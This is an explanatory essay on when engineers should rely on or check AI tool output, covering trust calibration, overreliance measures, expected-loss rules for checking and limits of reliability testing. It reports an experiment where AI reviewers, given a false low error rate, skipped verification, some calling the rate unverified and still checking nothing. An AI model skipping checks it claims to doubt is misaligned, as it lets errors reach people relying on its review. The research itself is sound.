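# When to rely on AI tools in high-stakes engineering work, and when to check them

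## What it means to rely on an AI tool appropriately

Appropriate reliance on an AI tool means accepting its output when it is right and rejecting or correcting it when it is wrong. The term comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines, whose researchers had spent decades studying autopilots, alarms and plant controllers before engineers began asking language models for design calculations. At the end of 2026, engineers use AI tools to write and review code, draft designs and calculations, and plan operations. AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with many steps, often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. As recently as February, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in the *International AI Safety Report* that agents could reliably complete some jobs of about half an hour.

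A structural engineer might ask an AI tool to size a steel floor beam that spans 6 metres, rests on a simple support at each end and carries 20 kilonewtons per metre. The tool returns a tidy page that lists the loads, gives a maximum bending moment of 60 kilonewton-metres and picks a steel section for that moment. The correct moment is 90 kilonewton-metres, from the formula wL²/8, where w is the load per metre and L is the span. The tool used wL²/12, which gives the moment at the ends of a beam fixed rigidly at both ends. The chosen beam is too weak by a wide margin, but the page reads as well as a correct one would. A programmer faces the same problem when a tool submits a code change with sensible names, clear comments and a date calculation that fails in leap years.

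Either engineer can accept the output, check it, or discard it and redo the work. Checking here means verifying the output against something other than its plausibility, such as a test, a simulation or a separate calculation. Plausibility is a poor guide to accuracy. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft synthesis of about fifty papers by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, reports that users often treat the fluency, length and speed of an output as signs of its accuracy.

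### Trust and reliance

Trust and reliance are different things, and either can easily occur without the other. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is what the person does. Lee and See place an intention between the two, which circumstances can block or override. An engineer may trust an analysis tool but work by hand because setting up the model would take longer than doing the calculation. Another may distrust the tool but use its answer because the drawings are due at five. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, describe a client who does not trust a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option.

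Some researchers define trust differently, as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) uses this definition but distinguishes trust from reliance, which is whether people act on the advice.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that participants' stated reliance on an AI system correlated only moderately with how often they followed its recommendations (r = 0.425). Stated reliance accounted for about 18 percent of the variation in what people did. An employer who asks engineers whether they trust a tool will learn something about their attitude but rather little about which outputs they accept without checking.

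### From control rooms to calibrated trust

Concern about people supervising machines predates AI tools. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, looked at process plants, where designers automated whatever they could and left operators to do the rest and monitor the automation. She argued that people monitor badly however hard they try. Even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Skills fade without use, so the operator who must take over in an emergency has had little recent practice. The owner also installed the controller because it outperforms the operator, yet expects the operator to confirm that it is working properly. Bainbridge concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task", because the computer weighs more factors, faster, than any person can follow in real time,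 and the operator can at best judge whether its decisions look acceptable.

The argument from speed is much weaker in a design office, where an engineer can take as long as necessary to check a beam calculation, though it still holds wherever an agent acts on a live system. The argument from skill applies fully in a design office, because an engineer who has not worked out a bending moment by hand for three years is less likely to feel that 60 is too low. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

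In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley named three ways the use of automation goes wrong. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which leads people to monitor it poorly and make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped, often because of false alarms. Designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the fault is, so most alarms turn out to be false and operators stop responding. Engineers may likewise start ignoring a code review tool that flags twenty harmless lines for every real defect. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without considering how it affects the performance of the people around it.

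Lee and See asked what drives misuse and disuse. In one example of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In an example of disuse, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. Lee and See argued that both happen because people's trust often doesn't match what the automation can do. They called a good match calibration, trust that exceeds the automation's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust.

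Calibration is easy to confuse with reliability. A tool's reliability is the share of its outputs that are right. Calibration is how closely that share matches what a user believes it to be, or the confidence the tool attaches to its own answers. A user can be badly calibrated about a reliable tool, for example by thinking it is right 80 times in 100 when it is right 95 times. If a tool is right only 60 times in 100, it is unreliable, but an engineer who knows that figure is well calibrated and can plan the checking around it.

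A single figure for a whole tool may still mislead. Lee and See therefore added two more criteria for trust. Resolution means that trust rises and falls appreciably as capability does, and specificity means that trust is tied to particular functions. If a tool handles simple beams almost perfectly and continuous beams (those that run over several supports) much less well, an engineer needs to judge its reliability separately for each type.

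### Four outcomes

Appropriate reliance is usually defined as agreeing with the AI when it is right and disagreeing when it is wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) repeats this definition but notes that the literature has not settled on one. To measure appropriate reliance, Schemmer and colleagues borrowed a procedure from research on human advisers, in which a person decides alone, sees the advice, and decides again. When the first decision and the advice differ and one of them is right, there are four possible outcomes: the person can keep the first decision or switch to the advice, and either choice can be right or wrong.

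| First decision | AI advice | Final decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Follows the advice | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps own answer | Incorrect self-reliance (underreliance) |
| Right | Wrong | Follows the advice | Overreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps own answer | Correct self-reliance |

An engineer who calculated 90 for the beam but changed it to 60 after seeing the tool's page would be overrelying on the tool. Schemmer and colleagues turn the counts into two rates. Relative AI reliance is the number of cases of correct AI reliance divided by the number of cases where the person began wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is the number of cases of correct self-reliance divided by the number of cases where the person began right and the advice was wrong. Someone who could always tell good advice from bad would score 1 on both.

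Two rates are necessary because a single acceptance rate doesn't show whether an engineer accepted the tool's answers when they were right and rejected them when they were wrong. Suppose two engineers each answer 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a given beam passes, and their first answer differs from the tool's every time. The tool is right on 70 and wrong on 30. Each engineer accepts the tool's answer 70 times.

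| | Engineer A | Engineer B |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted, of 70 | 67 | 49 |
| Wrong outputs accepted, of 30 | 3 | 21 |
| All outputs accepted | 70 | 70 |
| Relative AI reliance | 96% | 70% |
| Relative self-reliance | 90% | 30% |
| Final answers right, of 100 | 94 | 58 |

Engineer B accepts 70 percent of the right outputs and 70 percent of the wrong ones, which is no better than choosing at random. If B had accepted every output without reading it, 70 answers would have been right instead of 58.

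The figures for Engineer B come from *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025), which works out the general case for reviewers who see the advice at once. If a tool is right with probability p, and a reviewer who cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones accepts a share A of them, the expected share of right decisions is Ap + (1 − A)(1 − p). With both at 0.7, that comes to 0.49 + 0.09, or 0.58. When p is above 0.5, such a reviewer's expected accuracy can never exceed the tool's. With the same tool and acceptance rate, accuracy can range from 40 to 100 percent, depending on which outputs the reviewer accepts. Good tools also leave less room for rejection. If a tool is right 90 percent of the time, a reviewer who accepts 80 percent or fewer of its outputs cannot beat it, even by rejecting every wrong one.

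This arithmetic overstates the harm of rejecting a right answer, because it assumes that a wrong one takes its place. In practice, an engineer who rejects a correct calculation usually redoes it, so most of B's 21 needless rejections would only add time. The 21 wrong outputs that B accepted are more serious because they would be used in the building.

Real people can be closer to B than we would like. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong advice only 38 to 40 percent of the time. Schemmer and colleagues found the opposite tendency when they asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. Participants who saw advice without explanations kept their own correct answer against wrong advice in 72 percent of cases, but adopted correct advice in only 30 percent. The two rates can also move in opposite directions. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), von Felten, Schöning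 and colleagues gave 46 people two diagnostic tools, each correct in half the cases shown. One tool's training data contained far too many cases of dengue fever. With that tool, participants kept their own correct answers more often than with the other tool (75 percent versus 58) and adopted correct advice far less often (12 percent versus 55).

### When person and tool agree

The table of outcomes leaves out every case in which the engineer's first decision matches the tool's advice. Suppose she works out 90, the tool also returns 90, and she submits 90. The record doesn't show whether the tool settled her doubts or she barely glanced at it. If both had arrived at 60, the final figure would be wrong, but we couldn't say the tool had misled her, because she had made the error on her own. As von Felten and colleagues point out, she may have agreed with the tool based on her own judgement.

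Not all researchers follow this rule. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies. Ten used the measure of Schemmer and colleagues, and ten used an older one that counts a shared mistake as overreliance, so rates of overreliance from different studies are often not comparable. Twenty of the 22 also used novices as participants, so their numbers may not apply to engineers.

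The difficulty is worse at work because engineers commonly see the tool's answer before forming their own. There is then no first decision to compare with the final one, and a log of accepted outputs gives only the 70 in the table. Agreeing with an AI's conclusion can also make people scrutinize its reasoning less, according to earlier evidence cited in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*. For a match to count as evidence, an engineer has to reach her own figure before she sees the tool's.

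A problem with the four outcomes is that they grade a decision by how it turned out. Fok and Weld, quoted by Passi and colleagues, imagine a person who has historically been right 60 percent of the time and an AI that is right 99.999 percent of the time. If the person is unsure, following the AI is sensible, even on the rare occasion when the AI is wrong. Fok and Weld call this grading by strategy rather than by outcome. An engineer deciding whether to rely on an AI has only the strategy to go on, because she does not yet know which outputs are wrong.

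An output can also be partly right. Liao points out in *Facilitating Appropriate Reliance on AI* that people who work with language models adopt part of an output, edit it, or take only an idea from it. The engineer might well keep the tool's list of loads but replace its formula.

### Errors of commission and omission

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid's wrong advice or to miss problems the aid does not flag. Skitka calls these errors of commission and errors of omission in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Adopting the moment of 60 is an error of commission. An error of omission occurs when an AI review tool does not flag a faulty code change and the human reviewer does not look for the fault, which they would have found without the tool.

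In Skitka's simulated flight task, students with a monitoring aid missed an average of 2.44 of the 6 events it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for students without the aid. The aided students also followed 3.92 of its 6 wrong prompts, although they knew their other instruments were accurate. They overrelied on the aid even though they believed it was less reliable than it was. They still handled more of the 100 events correctly than the unaided students did. In practice, missed events are harder to trace than wrong prompts that were followed, because a log of accepted and rejected suggestions doesn't record warnings that the tool never gave.

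### What is different about engineering

Participants in the hotel review experiment earned 12 cents for each right answer. The stakes are higher in engineering, where an undersized beam can kill somebody. The beam may stand for years before a load exceeds what it can carry, and by then the concrete has set around it and the engineer has moved on. In software, a team can often withdraw a faulty code change in minutes, but that does not restore any records the change has already corrupted.

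Engineers can, however, test much of what a tool gives them, unlike personal or moral advice, which may have no single correct answer. Checking an answer can also be far easier than finding it. Fok and Weld use the example of a maze. A reader told only "yes, there is a way through" has to solve the maze to check the answer, but can confirm a path drawn on it in a moment. An engineer can also check the beam answer easily, without remembering a formula. Each support carries half the total load, or 60 kilonewtons. For one half of the beam, the moment at the middle is 60 × 3 from the support, less 60 × 1.5 from the load on that half, which leaves 90. This check takes perhaps a minute and shows that the tool's answer of 60 is wrong.

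Such a check won't catch an error in the inputs the engineer copies from the tool. If the floor will carry 30 kilonewtons per metre but she takes the figure of 20 from the tool's page, her sum and a corrected version of the tool's calculation will both come out at 90, and the beam will still be too weak.

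## When a check is worth its cost

A hand check of the beam takes about a minute, and few engineers would skip it. Most checks take longer. Tracing a set of loads back to the drawings may take an hour, and writing a proper test for new software may take a day. Whether such a check is worth the time depends on how often the tool is wrong, what share of its errors the check catches, and how much damage an uncaught error would do.

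### The expected-loss rule

Suppose an output is right with probability q, which an engineer has to estimate from the tool's record on similar work. If she accepts a wrong output, the error eventually causes a loss L, measured in money. Her expected loss from accepting the output without a check is (1 − q)L.

Checking costs c whether or not it turns anything up. It also misses some errors, so a share r of outputs, the residual error rate, will still be wrong afterwards. The expected cost of checking is c + rL. Checking is the better choice when

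c + rL < (1 − q)L,

and dividing by L and rearranging gives

q < 1 − r − c/L.

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, states this as a proposition for deciding which fields of a scanned invoice or bank statement a person should review. Lonkar concludes that no single confidence threshold suits every field, because fields differ in how serious an error is and in how well reviewers catch it. The algebra is not specific to invoices, so the same conclusion applies in a design office. A policy of reviewing any output with a confidence below 95 percent would be too strict for a meeting summary and far too lax for a crane lift.

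People who run checks often have a better idea of the share of errors a check catches than of the share of outputs still wrong afterwards. Call the share it catches d. After the check, (1 − q)(1 − d) of the outputs are still wrong, and putting this in place of r turns the rule into

(1 − q) × d × L > c.

The left side is the loss an engineer can expect the check to prevent. Someone still has to repair any error the check catches, so L should strictly be the extra cost of finding it late.

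### A worked example

If a tool is wrong 3 percent of the time and a check catches 70 percent of its errors, the check prevents $21 of expected loss for every $1,000 at stake (0.03 × 0.7 = 0.021). If the check costs $150, perhaps an hour of an engineer's time, it is worth doing when more than about $7,100 is at stake.

| Loss if an error escapes | Expected loss without a check | Loss the check prevents | Expected loss that remains | Worth $150? |
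|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $30 | $21 | $9 | No |
| $100,000 | $3,000 | $2,100 | $900 | Yes |
| $50 million | $1.5 million | $1.05 million | $450,000 | Yes |

The break-even loss is $150 divided by 0.021, or about $7,100. Rerunning a script would cost much less than that, while having a contractor strengthen a steel frame on site would cost far more, as would a collapse.

At $50 million, one $150 check is not enough, because it leaves $450,000 of expected loss. A better check that caught 95 percent of errors would reduce that loss by $375,000, so it would be worth up to $375,000 more than the original check. Repeating the original check would catch a smaller share of the remaining errors than it caught the first time, because an engineer who overlooked a missing load once will probably overlook it again. A colleague who starts from the drawings may notice it.

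At the same hourly rate, a one-minute check costs $2.50. If it also catches 70 percent of errors, it pays for itself when an error would cost about $120 or more.

### Why a good tool can still need checking

In this example r is 0.03 × 0.3, or 0.9 percent, and both versions of the rule give the same break-even loss. They disagree if the tool changes and the office keeps using the old r. Suppose a new version of the tool is wrong only 0.5 percent of the time. With r still at 0.9 percent, checking would require 0.995 to be less than 0.991 − c/L, which is false for any L, so the office would stop reviewing even an output whose failure would cost $50 million. But with d at 0.7, checking that output prevents an expected loss of 0.005 × 0.7 × $50 million, or $175,000, for $150. The better tool raises the break-even loss to about $43,000, so the office can drop checks only where an error would cost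 less than that.

The residual error rate, r, shouldn't be treated as a constant, because it depends on how often the tool is wrong before the check. If a tool is wrong 0.5 percent of the time, the residual rate can't be 0.9 percent unless reviewers turn some right outputs into wrong ones.

AI reviewers sometimes replace right answers with wrong ones. In *Who Should Verify?*, Bui and Mai (2026) had AI models review another model's answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions. That model had answered 786 correctly. One reviewer, Haiku-4-5, corrected 98 wrong answers but changed 122 right answers to wrong ones, which lowered the score to 762. Another, GPT-5.4-mini, corrected 93 and made 66 right answers wrong, which raised the score to 813. The two reviewers had done equally well when they answered the questions themselves.

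If s is the share of right outputs that a reviewer spoils, the rule becomes

[(1 − q)d − qs] × L > c.

GPT-5.4-mini caught 43 percent of the errors and made 8 percent of the right answers wrong. If those rates held for other tools, its review would add more errors than it removed for any tool that was wrong less than about 16 percent of the time, and the harm would grow with L. An engineer can avoid most of this harm by running a test or a calculation when the reviewer objects, and changing the output only if the result confirms the objection.

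### How long to keep looking

An engineer also decides how long to spend on a check. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models this with a formula from search theory. If an output contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/k), where k is the average time it takes to find one. Each further minute adds less to that chance than the one before, and the engineer should stop when another minute would save less than a minute of later work.

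In Lijo's example, k is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10, and a missed error wastes 600. Checking is worth starting only if the tool's error rate is above 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85 percent. The best checking time is k times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the tool's error rate to that threshold. That is about 6 minutes for a tool that is wrong 3 percent of the time and about 18 minutes for one that is wrong 30 percent of the time.

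In both cases, 0.85 percent of the final outputs are wrong. A better tool makes the work faster but doesn't lower the final error rate until the tool is good enough to use without checking. An office that tracked only that rate would see the same figure with each new tool and might conclude that its reviewers can't catch any more errors, when they were choosing to spend less time checking.

Underestimating the tool's error rate causes a larger loss than overestimating it. In this example, a reviewer who believes the rate is a tenth of its true value loses 33.5 minutes per task, provided the true rate is above 8.5 percent. A reviewer who believes it is ten times its true value loses 7 minutes. The residual rate is constant under the assumed search formula but not under others that Lijo tried. Even under those formulas, overtrust never made the work slower or better.

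### AI reviewers who knew the odds

Lijo then tested the model on AI reviewers. Each reviewer, an instance of Claude Sonnet 5.5, received a brief with nine financial figures for three companies. The brief was either correct or contained one wrong figure that Lijo had planted. The reviewer could look up the source one line at a time, and a full check took nine lookups. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each escaped error as 10 hours. A full check therefore counted as 27 minutes against a possible loss of 600 minutes, and broke even at an error rate of 27/600, or 4.5 percent.

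When Lijo told the reviewers the true error rate, they made either no lookups or all nine in 96 percent of 120 reviews. At an error rate of 2 percent, three in four checked nothing. At 5 percent, just above break-even, 54 percent checked every line, and at 10 percent and above, all of them did.

The reviewers had done the calculation in their instructions, but they had compared only two options. In a separate test, a single lookup caught 32 percent of the planted errors. At an error rate of 5 percent, one lookup would save an average of 0.05 × 0.32 × 600, or 9.6 minutes, per brief and take 3 minutes. A full check would save 30 minutes and take 27. After subtracting the time each check takes, the single lookup would save more, but only by about four minutes per brief.

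False information did much more damage. Lijo told some reviewers that the error rate was 3 percent when it was actually 30 percent. In 29 of those 40 reviews, the reviewer looked nothing up, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5 percent of briefs. None got through when reviewers knew the true rate. The misinformed reviewers saved 21 minutes per brief but let through errors worth 135 minutes. A warning to treat the stated rate as unverified didn't help. In 26 of 40 reviews, the AI called the rate unverified and then checked nothing.

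The experiment tested one model on one kind of task, with the costs stated in the model's instructions, and it is not evidence about how people behave. It is relevant to teams that use one AI model to review another's work, because the reviewer can stop checking if its instructions understate the other model's error rate.

### A cheap check before an expensive one

When every output of a given kind has the same q and L, the rule gives the same answer for all of them. An engineer can do better with a signal that separates doubtful outputs from safe ones, such as an automated test or a second model's score. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani et al., 2026) proves that the best policy then has two thresholds. The engineer accepts outputs that score above the upper threshold, rejects those below the lower one, and sends the rest to a more thorough check.

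Comparing the expected costs in money shows why. Let w be the probability that an output is correct, given its score on the cheap check. Accepting the output has an expected cost of (1 − w)L, where L is the cost of accepting a wrong output. Rejecting it has an expected cost of wG, where G is the cost of redoing a correct output. The full check costs c, and Kiyani and colleagues treat its result as final. As w rises, accepting becomes cheaper and rejecting becomes more expensive, so the full check can be the cheapest option only at intermediate values of w.

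With c at $150 and G at $600, the engineer should reject outputs with less than a 25 percent chance of being right. She can accept outputs above 85 percent if an error would cost $1,000, and above 99.85 percent if it would cost $100,000. If an error would cost $50 million, the threshold rises to 99.9997 percent. No quick score could credibly support that much confidence, so at those stakes the score is useful only for rejecting bad work early.

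The quick check's scores must be calibrated and also sharp, which means often close to 0 or 1. A checker that gives every output from a 97-percent-accurate tool a score of 97 percent is perfectly calibrated but useless for sorting correct outputs from incorrect ones.

Kiyani and colleagues tested a version of the policy that adjusts its two thresholds as results come in. On small Sudoku puzzles, an AI model solved 44.2 percent when every step was thoroughly checked, which took 5.32 thorough checks per puzzle. It solved 43.1 percent with 2.87 thorough checks under the policy, and 33.6 percent with the quick check alone. On the hardest mathematics problems, the quick check's scores separated right from wrong less clearly, and the policy saved fewer thorough checks. The number per problem fell from 2.8 to 2, and accuracy fell from 63.5 to 60 percent.

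The method also sends a few randomly chosen outputs to the full check, even when the scores look decisive. Without those spot checks, nobody would know if the simpler check started passing bad work.

Many tools provide no usable score. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) tested AI models on six kinds of financial document work and measured how much a person would have to review to keep errors below 1 percent. When a tool stated no confidence, a person had to review everything. When it had to cite its sources and state its confidence, the share fell to 49 percent, and errors stayed within the limit on new cases in 17 of 20 set-ups. Having the tool check its own work reduced the share to 44 percent, but this took more than twice as long as the plain tool, and errors stayed within the limit in only 16 of 20 set-ups. The stated confidence was also nearly useless on some tasks. For summaries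 of real filings, it separated right statements from wrong ones little better than chance.

Combining AI and human checks isn't always worth the setup. In simulations, *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) found that the combination saved the most when human checks were moderately expensive. It was best to rely mostly on people when human checks were cheap, and almost entirely on AI when they were very expensive.

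### When reviewers are short of time

So far c has been the price of a reviewer's hour. If other work is waiting, that hour also delays everything behind it in the queue. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, add this delay to the cost of review. In their model, a reviewer glances at each AI draft, judges the risk that it contains an error, and reviews it only if the risk exceeds

θ/(κK),

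where θ is the cost of reviewer time including the delay, κ is how quickly review removes risk, and K is the loss from an escaped error. The formula closely resembles the expected-loss rule, which sets the threshold at c/(dL). The difference is that θ rises with congestion, so a busier team should let riskier drafts through unchecked.

Bartolucci and Vivo compare two teams that receive the same number of drafts, but the second gets risky drafts more often. Its reviewers have more to do, so their time is more valuable, and the chance of error above which a draft gets reviewed rises from 10.6 to 32.9 percent. Only the first team reviews a draft with a one-in-five chance of error. Even when the chance is one in two, the second team spends nearly three-quarters less time on the review than the first. Busy periods often bring harder work too, so drafts may get less scrutiny when they need it most.

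The figures come from a model that the two authors have not fitted to a real workplace. The mechanism is still plausible, and it does not require careless reviewers, because each one keeps total losses from errors and delay as low as the available staff allow. Lonkar instead sets limits on critical errors in advance, then looks for a threshold that meets them with the reviewers available. If no threshold does, the tool does not qualify for unsupervised use. This seems safer for structural or medical work, because a shortage of reviewers then leads to a delay or a request for staff instead of an unnoticed rise in unchecked drafts.

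Reviewing and reworking AI drafts can also take more time than the tool saves. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, a task takes an hour by hand. Reviewing an AI draft takes half an hour, but 15 percent of drafts need rework that takes an average of 2 hours 20 minutes, so the average total is 51 minutes. If more than about 21 percent of drafts needed rework, doing the task by hand would be quicker on average.

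### Losses nobody can estimate

Engineers rarely know L, but they can work out the break-even loss and judge whether L is likely to exceed it. In the worked example, an engineer who thinks an error would cost between $20,000 and $2 million doesn't need a better estimate, because that whole range is above the break-even loss of $7,100. If her range is $1,000 to $50,000, she could look for a cheaper check. At $20 a check, the break-even loss falls to about $950, which is below her whole range.

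Lijo uses the same approach to judge whether a tool is worth having. In an experiment with a task that GPT-4 handled badly, consultants who had the model and some guidance on prompting finished 11.5 minutes sooner than those without the model, but were 24.5 percentage points less likely to be right. The tool saved time overall only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes.

L is the average loss across everything an error might lead to, so the typical loss can be a misleading guide to it. If 999 errors in 1,000 cost nothing and the other costs $50 million, the average is $50,000, and the $150 check is worth doing. An engineer who goes by her own experience may underestimate L, because she will probably have seen only the harmless errors.

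### Errors that repeat

The rule assesses each output separately, but an AI tool may repeat a mistake whenever the same situation arises. Suppose a tool designs 200 steel connections from one template, and a faulty connection costs $1,000 to fix. A $150 check is not worthwhile for any single connection. But if a mistake in the template would affect all 200, L is $200,000, and checking the template once prevents $4,200 of expected loss.

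Agreement among AI tools is also weaker evidence when they make the same errors. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models nine AI agents that vote on an answer. In one setting, each agent is wrong 20 percent of the time in ordinary cases, but in one case in ten a shared failure makes each of them wrong 90 percent of the time. A unanimous vote is then wrong about 24 percent of the time, more often than a five-to-four vote, which is wrong about 21 percent of the time. An independent checker with a 2 percent error rate would cut the errors in unanimous votes to 2 percent. A checker that always failed along with the agents would be wrong on 26 percent of those votes, slightly worse than no check. A second model from the same family may share more of the agents' failures than its users suppose.

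### Harm that cannot be undone

For some actions, the best choice is not to act, rather than to accept the AI's output or check it. In *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) study AI agents that act on stored information that may be out of date. They show that as the consequences of a mistake get worse, the best decision can move from acting, to checking first, to not acting.

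Suppose an agent proposes to delete a database that it believes nobody uses, but there is a 3 percent chance that somebody does. Keeping the database costs $10,000. A check costs $150 and is right 95 percent of the time, whether or not the database is in use. By Wang and colleagues' formulas, the agent should delete the database without checking if a mistake would cost less than about $32,000. Between $32,000 and about $6 million, it should check, and delete only if the check finds no users. Above that, it should keep the database without checking, because even if the check found no users, the remaining 0.16 percent chance that somebody needs the data would be too high to justify deletion.

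A perfect check would remove the upper limit, but such checks are rare. Making the action reversible is often easier and reduces L, for example by archiving the database for a year. The calculation also assumes that losses average out over many decisions. A small firm that would not survive a single $50 million loss should be more cautious than the rule implies.

### Harm to other people

The person who decides whether to check often bears little of the loss. Suppose an error would cost a firm $100,000 but the engineer responsible only $5,000, in lost bonus and unpaid evenings. A check that saves the firm $2,100 saves her $105, so to her it isn't worth $150 of her time. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) shows formally that workers who judge a tool correctly can still check too little for this reason. In the paper's model, a small difference in a worker's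 skill at finding errors can switch the best choice from careful checking to none.

A firm can make the same mistake at its customers' expense. Bartolucci and Vivo warn that an AI workflow looks cheaper than it is when customers, auditors or other teams have to clean up its errors. The firm can include those costs in L, but this still treats a dollar of harm to a stranger as equal to a dollar saved on checking.

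British safety law gives more weight to the benefit of a safety measure than to its cost. According to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), an employer must take a practicable measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE has no formula for what counts as grossly disproportionate. One rule of thumb, from the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear plant, sets the limit at three times the benefit for risks to workers, twice for low risks to the public and ten times for high ones. At a factor of ten, the break-even loss in the worked example falls from $7,100 to about $710. HSE also says that a cost-benefit analysis can't be the only argument for leaving a measure out, or a reason to undercut established good practice. For some work, safety standards fix the level of checking in advance.

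## How much a track record can show

The expected-loss rule depends on how often a tool is wrong, which an engineer usually estimates from the tool's past results. If a tool has sized 300 beams and someone has checked them all and found no errors, its error rate could still be as high as 1 percent.

### The rule of three

If a tool is wrong with probability p on each use, and the uses are independent, the chance that n uses all come out right is (1 − p)^n. With p at 1 percent and n at 300, that chance is 4.9 percent. A clean record of 300 would be a surprise from such a tool and a bigger surprise from a worse one. By convention, statisticians rule out any error rate that would produce a clean record less than 5 percent of the time, and call the highest remaining rate the 95 percent upper limit. To find it, set (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

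n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n.

| Upper limit on the error rate | Clean uses needed | Time at 20 checked uses per working day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 6 years |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 600 years |

When a track record is measured in days, such as the 60-day record Meta requires in code review, an engineer first needs to know how many checked uses it contains. Uses that share a cause of error shouldn't count separately, so 200 connections from one template are closer to one use than to 200.

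A zero-failure test is hard to pass. A tool that is wrong once in 200 uses has half the error rate that a 1 percent limit allows, but it has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 300 uses without an error. Showing that the error rate is below 1 percent takes about 475 uses if there is one error in the record, and about 630 if there are two. A formula in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives about 770 uses for a tool whose true error rate is half the limit.

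Restarting the count after each error invalidates the test. A tool that is wrong 1 percent of the time takes about 1,900 uses, on average, to go 300 in a row without an error, so an office that keeps restarting will eventually approve it.

In *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (LaVoie, Andujar Lugo and colleagues, 2026), four AI models each translated 151 written descriptions, such as one of a blood glucose meter, into SysMLv2, a formal language for modelling systems. A program checked whether each file followed the language's rules and sent error messages back to the AI until none remained. Only 51 percent of first attempts passed, but all 604 final versions did, which puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 0.5 percent. That limit applies only to errors in following the language's rules, because the program did not check whether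 the files matched the descriptions.

### Where testing runs out

Some systems need failure rates far below anything in the table. A common requirement for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini consider this reasonable in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), because even at that rate, 1,000 aircraft would have about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure over 30 years.

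Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long testers would have to wait to see flight software fail. If the software has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait for the first failure to 114 years.

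Repairing faults as they appear doesn't shorten the testing nearly enough, because the faults that cause frequent failures appear first and the ones that remain cause failures only rarely. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, increasing the mean time to failure by a factor of 3.6 took nearly 12 times as much testing. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and ruling that out by testing takes another long run without failures.

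Littlewood and Strigini argue that someone who starts with no opinion about a system and watches it run for 1,000 hours without failure should give even odds that it will run for another 1,000. To justify even odds on a billion hours, that person would have to watch it run for a billion hours without failure or have strong evidence from elsewhere.

There is no single failure rate at which testing stops being useful. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini objected to claims that they had set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. Butler and Finelli also made an exception for systems that run rarely but take little time to test. If software receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing takes 1.3 years instead of more than a million.

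AI design tools can fit this exception. An office that sizes 20 beams a day could run many thousands of beam problems through the tool overnight, but it would also need a reliable way to mark the answers. A short program with the right formula can do this for simple beams, but nobody has such a program for judging an excavation plan. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that cheap computing has shifted the doubt from the number of tests to the reliability of the test equipment and the "oracle", which is whatever decides if an answer is right.

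### What can supplement testing

A proof can cover every input, not just the sample a test covers. But the proof may contain a mistake, and it applies to a formal description that may not match the real product or its surroundings. For example, a programmer could prove that a calculator returns a bending moment of wL²/8 for every load and span, but an engineer could still use it for a balcony beam held at one end, where the moment is four times as large. Proof tools had improved by 2011, but Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

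Simple designs make proof and analysis more practical. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that engineers can analyse a system's reliability accurately only if few of its parts interact. An engineer using an AI tool can apply this by asking for a short script that does one calculation instead of a large program that does twenty.

An office may be able to show a much lower error rate by adding a separate check. If a tool is wrong once in 100 uses and the check misses one in 100 of those errors, only one output in 10,000 should be wrong after the check. The office could support each one-in-100 rate with about 300 trials without a failure, while testing the tool and check together would take 30,000. The smaller number of trials is enough only if the check catches the tool's real errors as reliably as it caught errors in its own trials.

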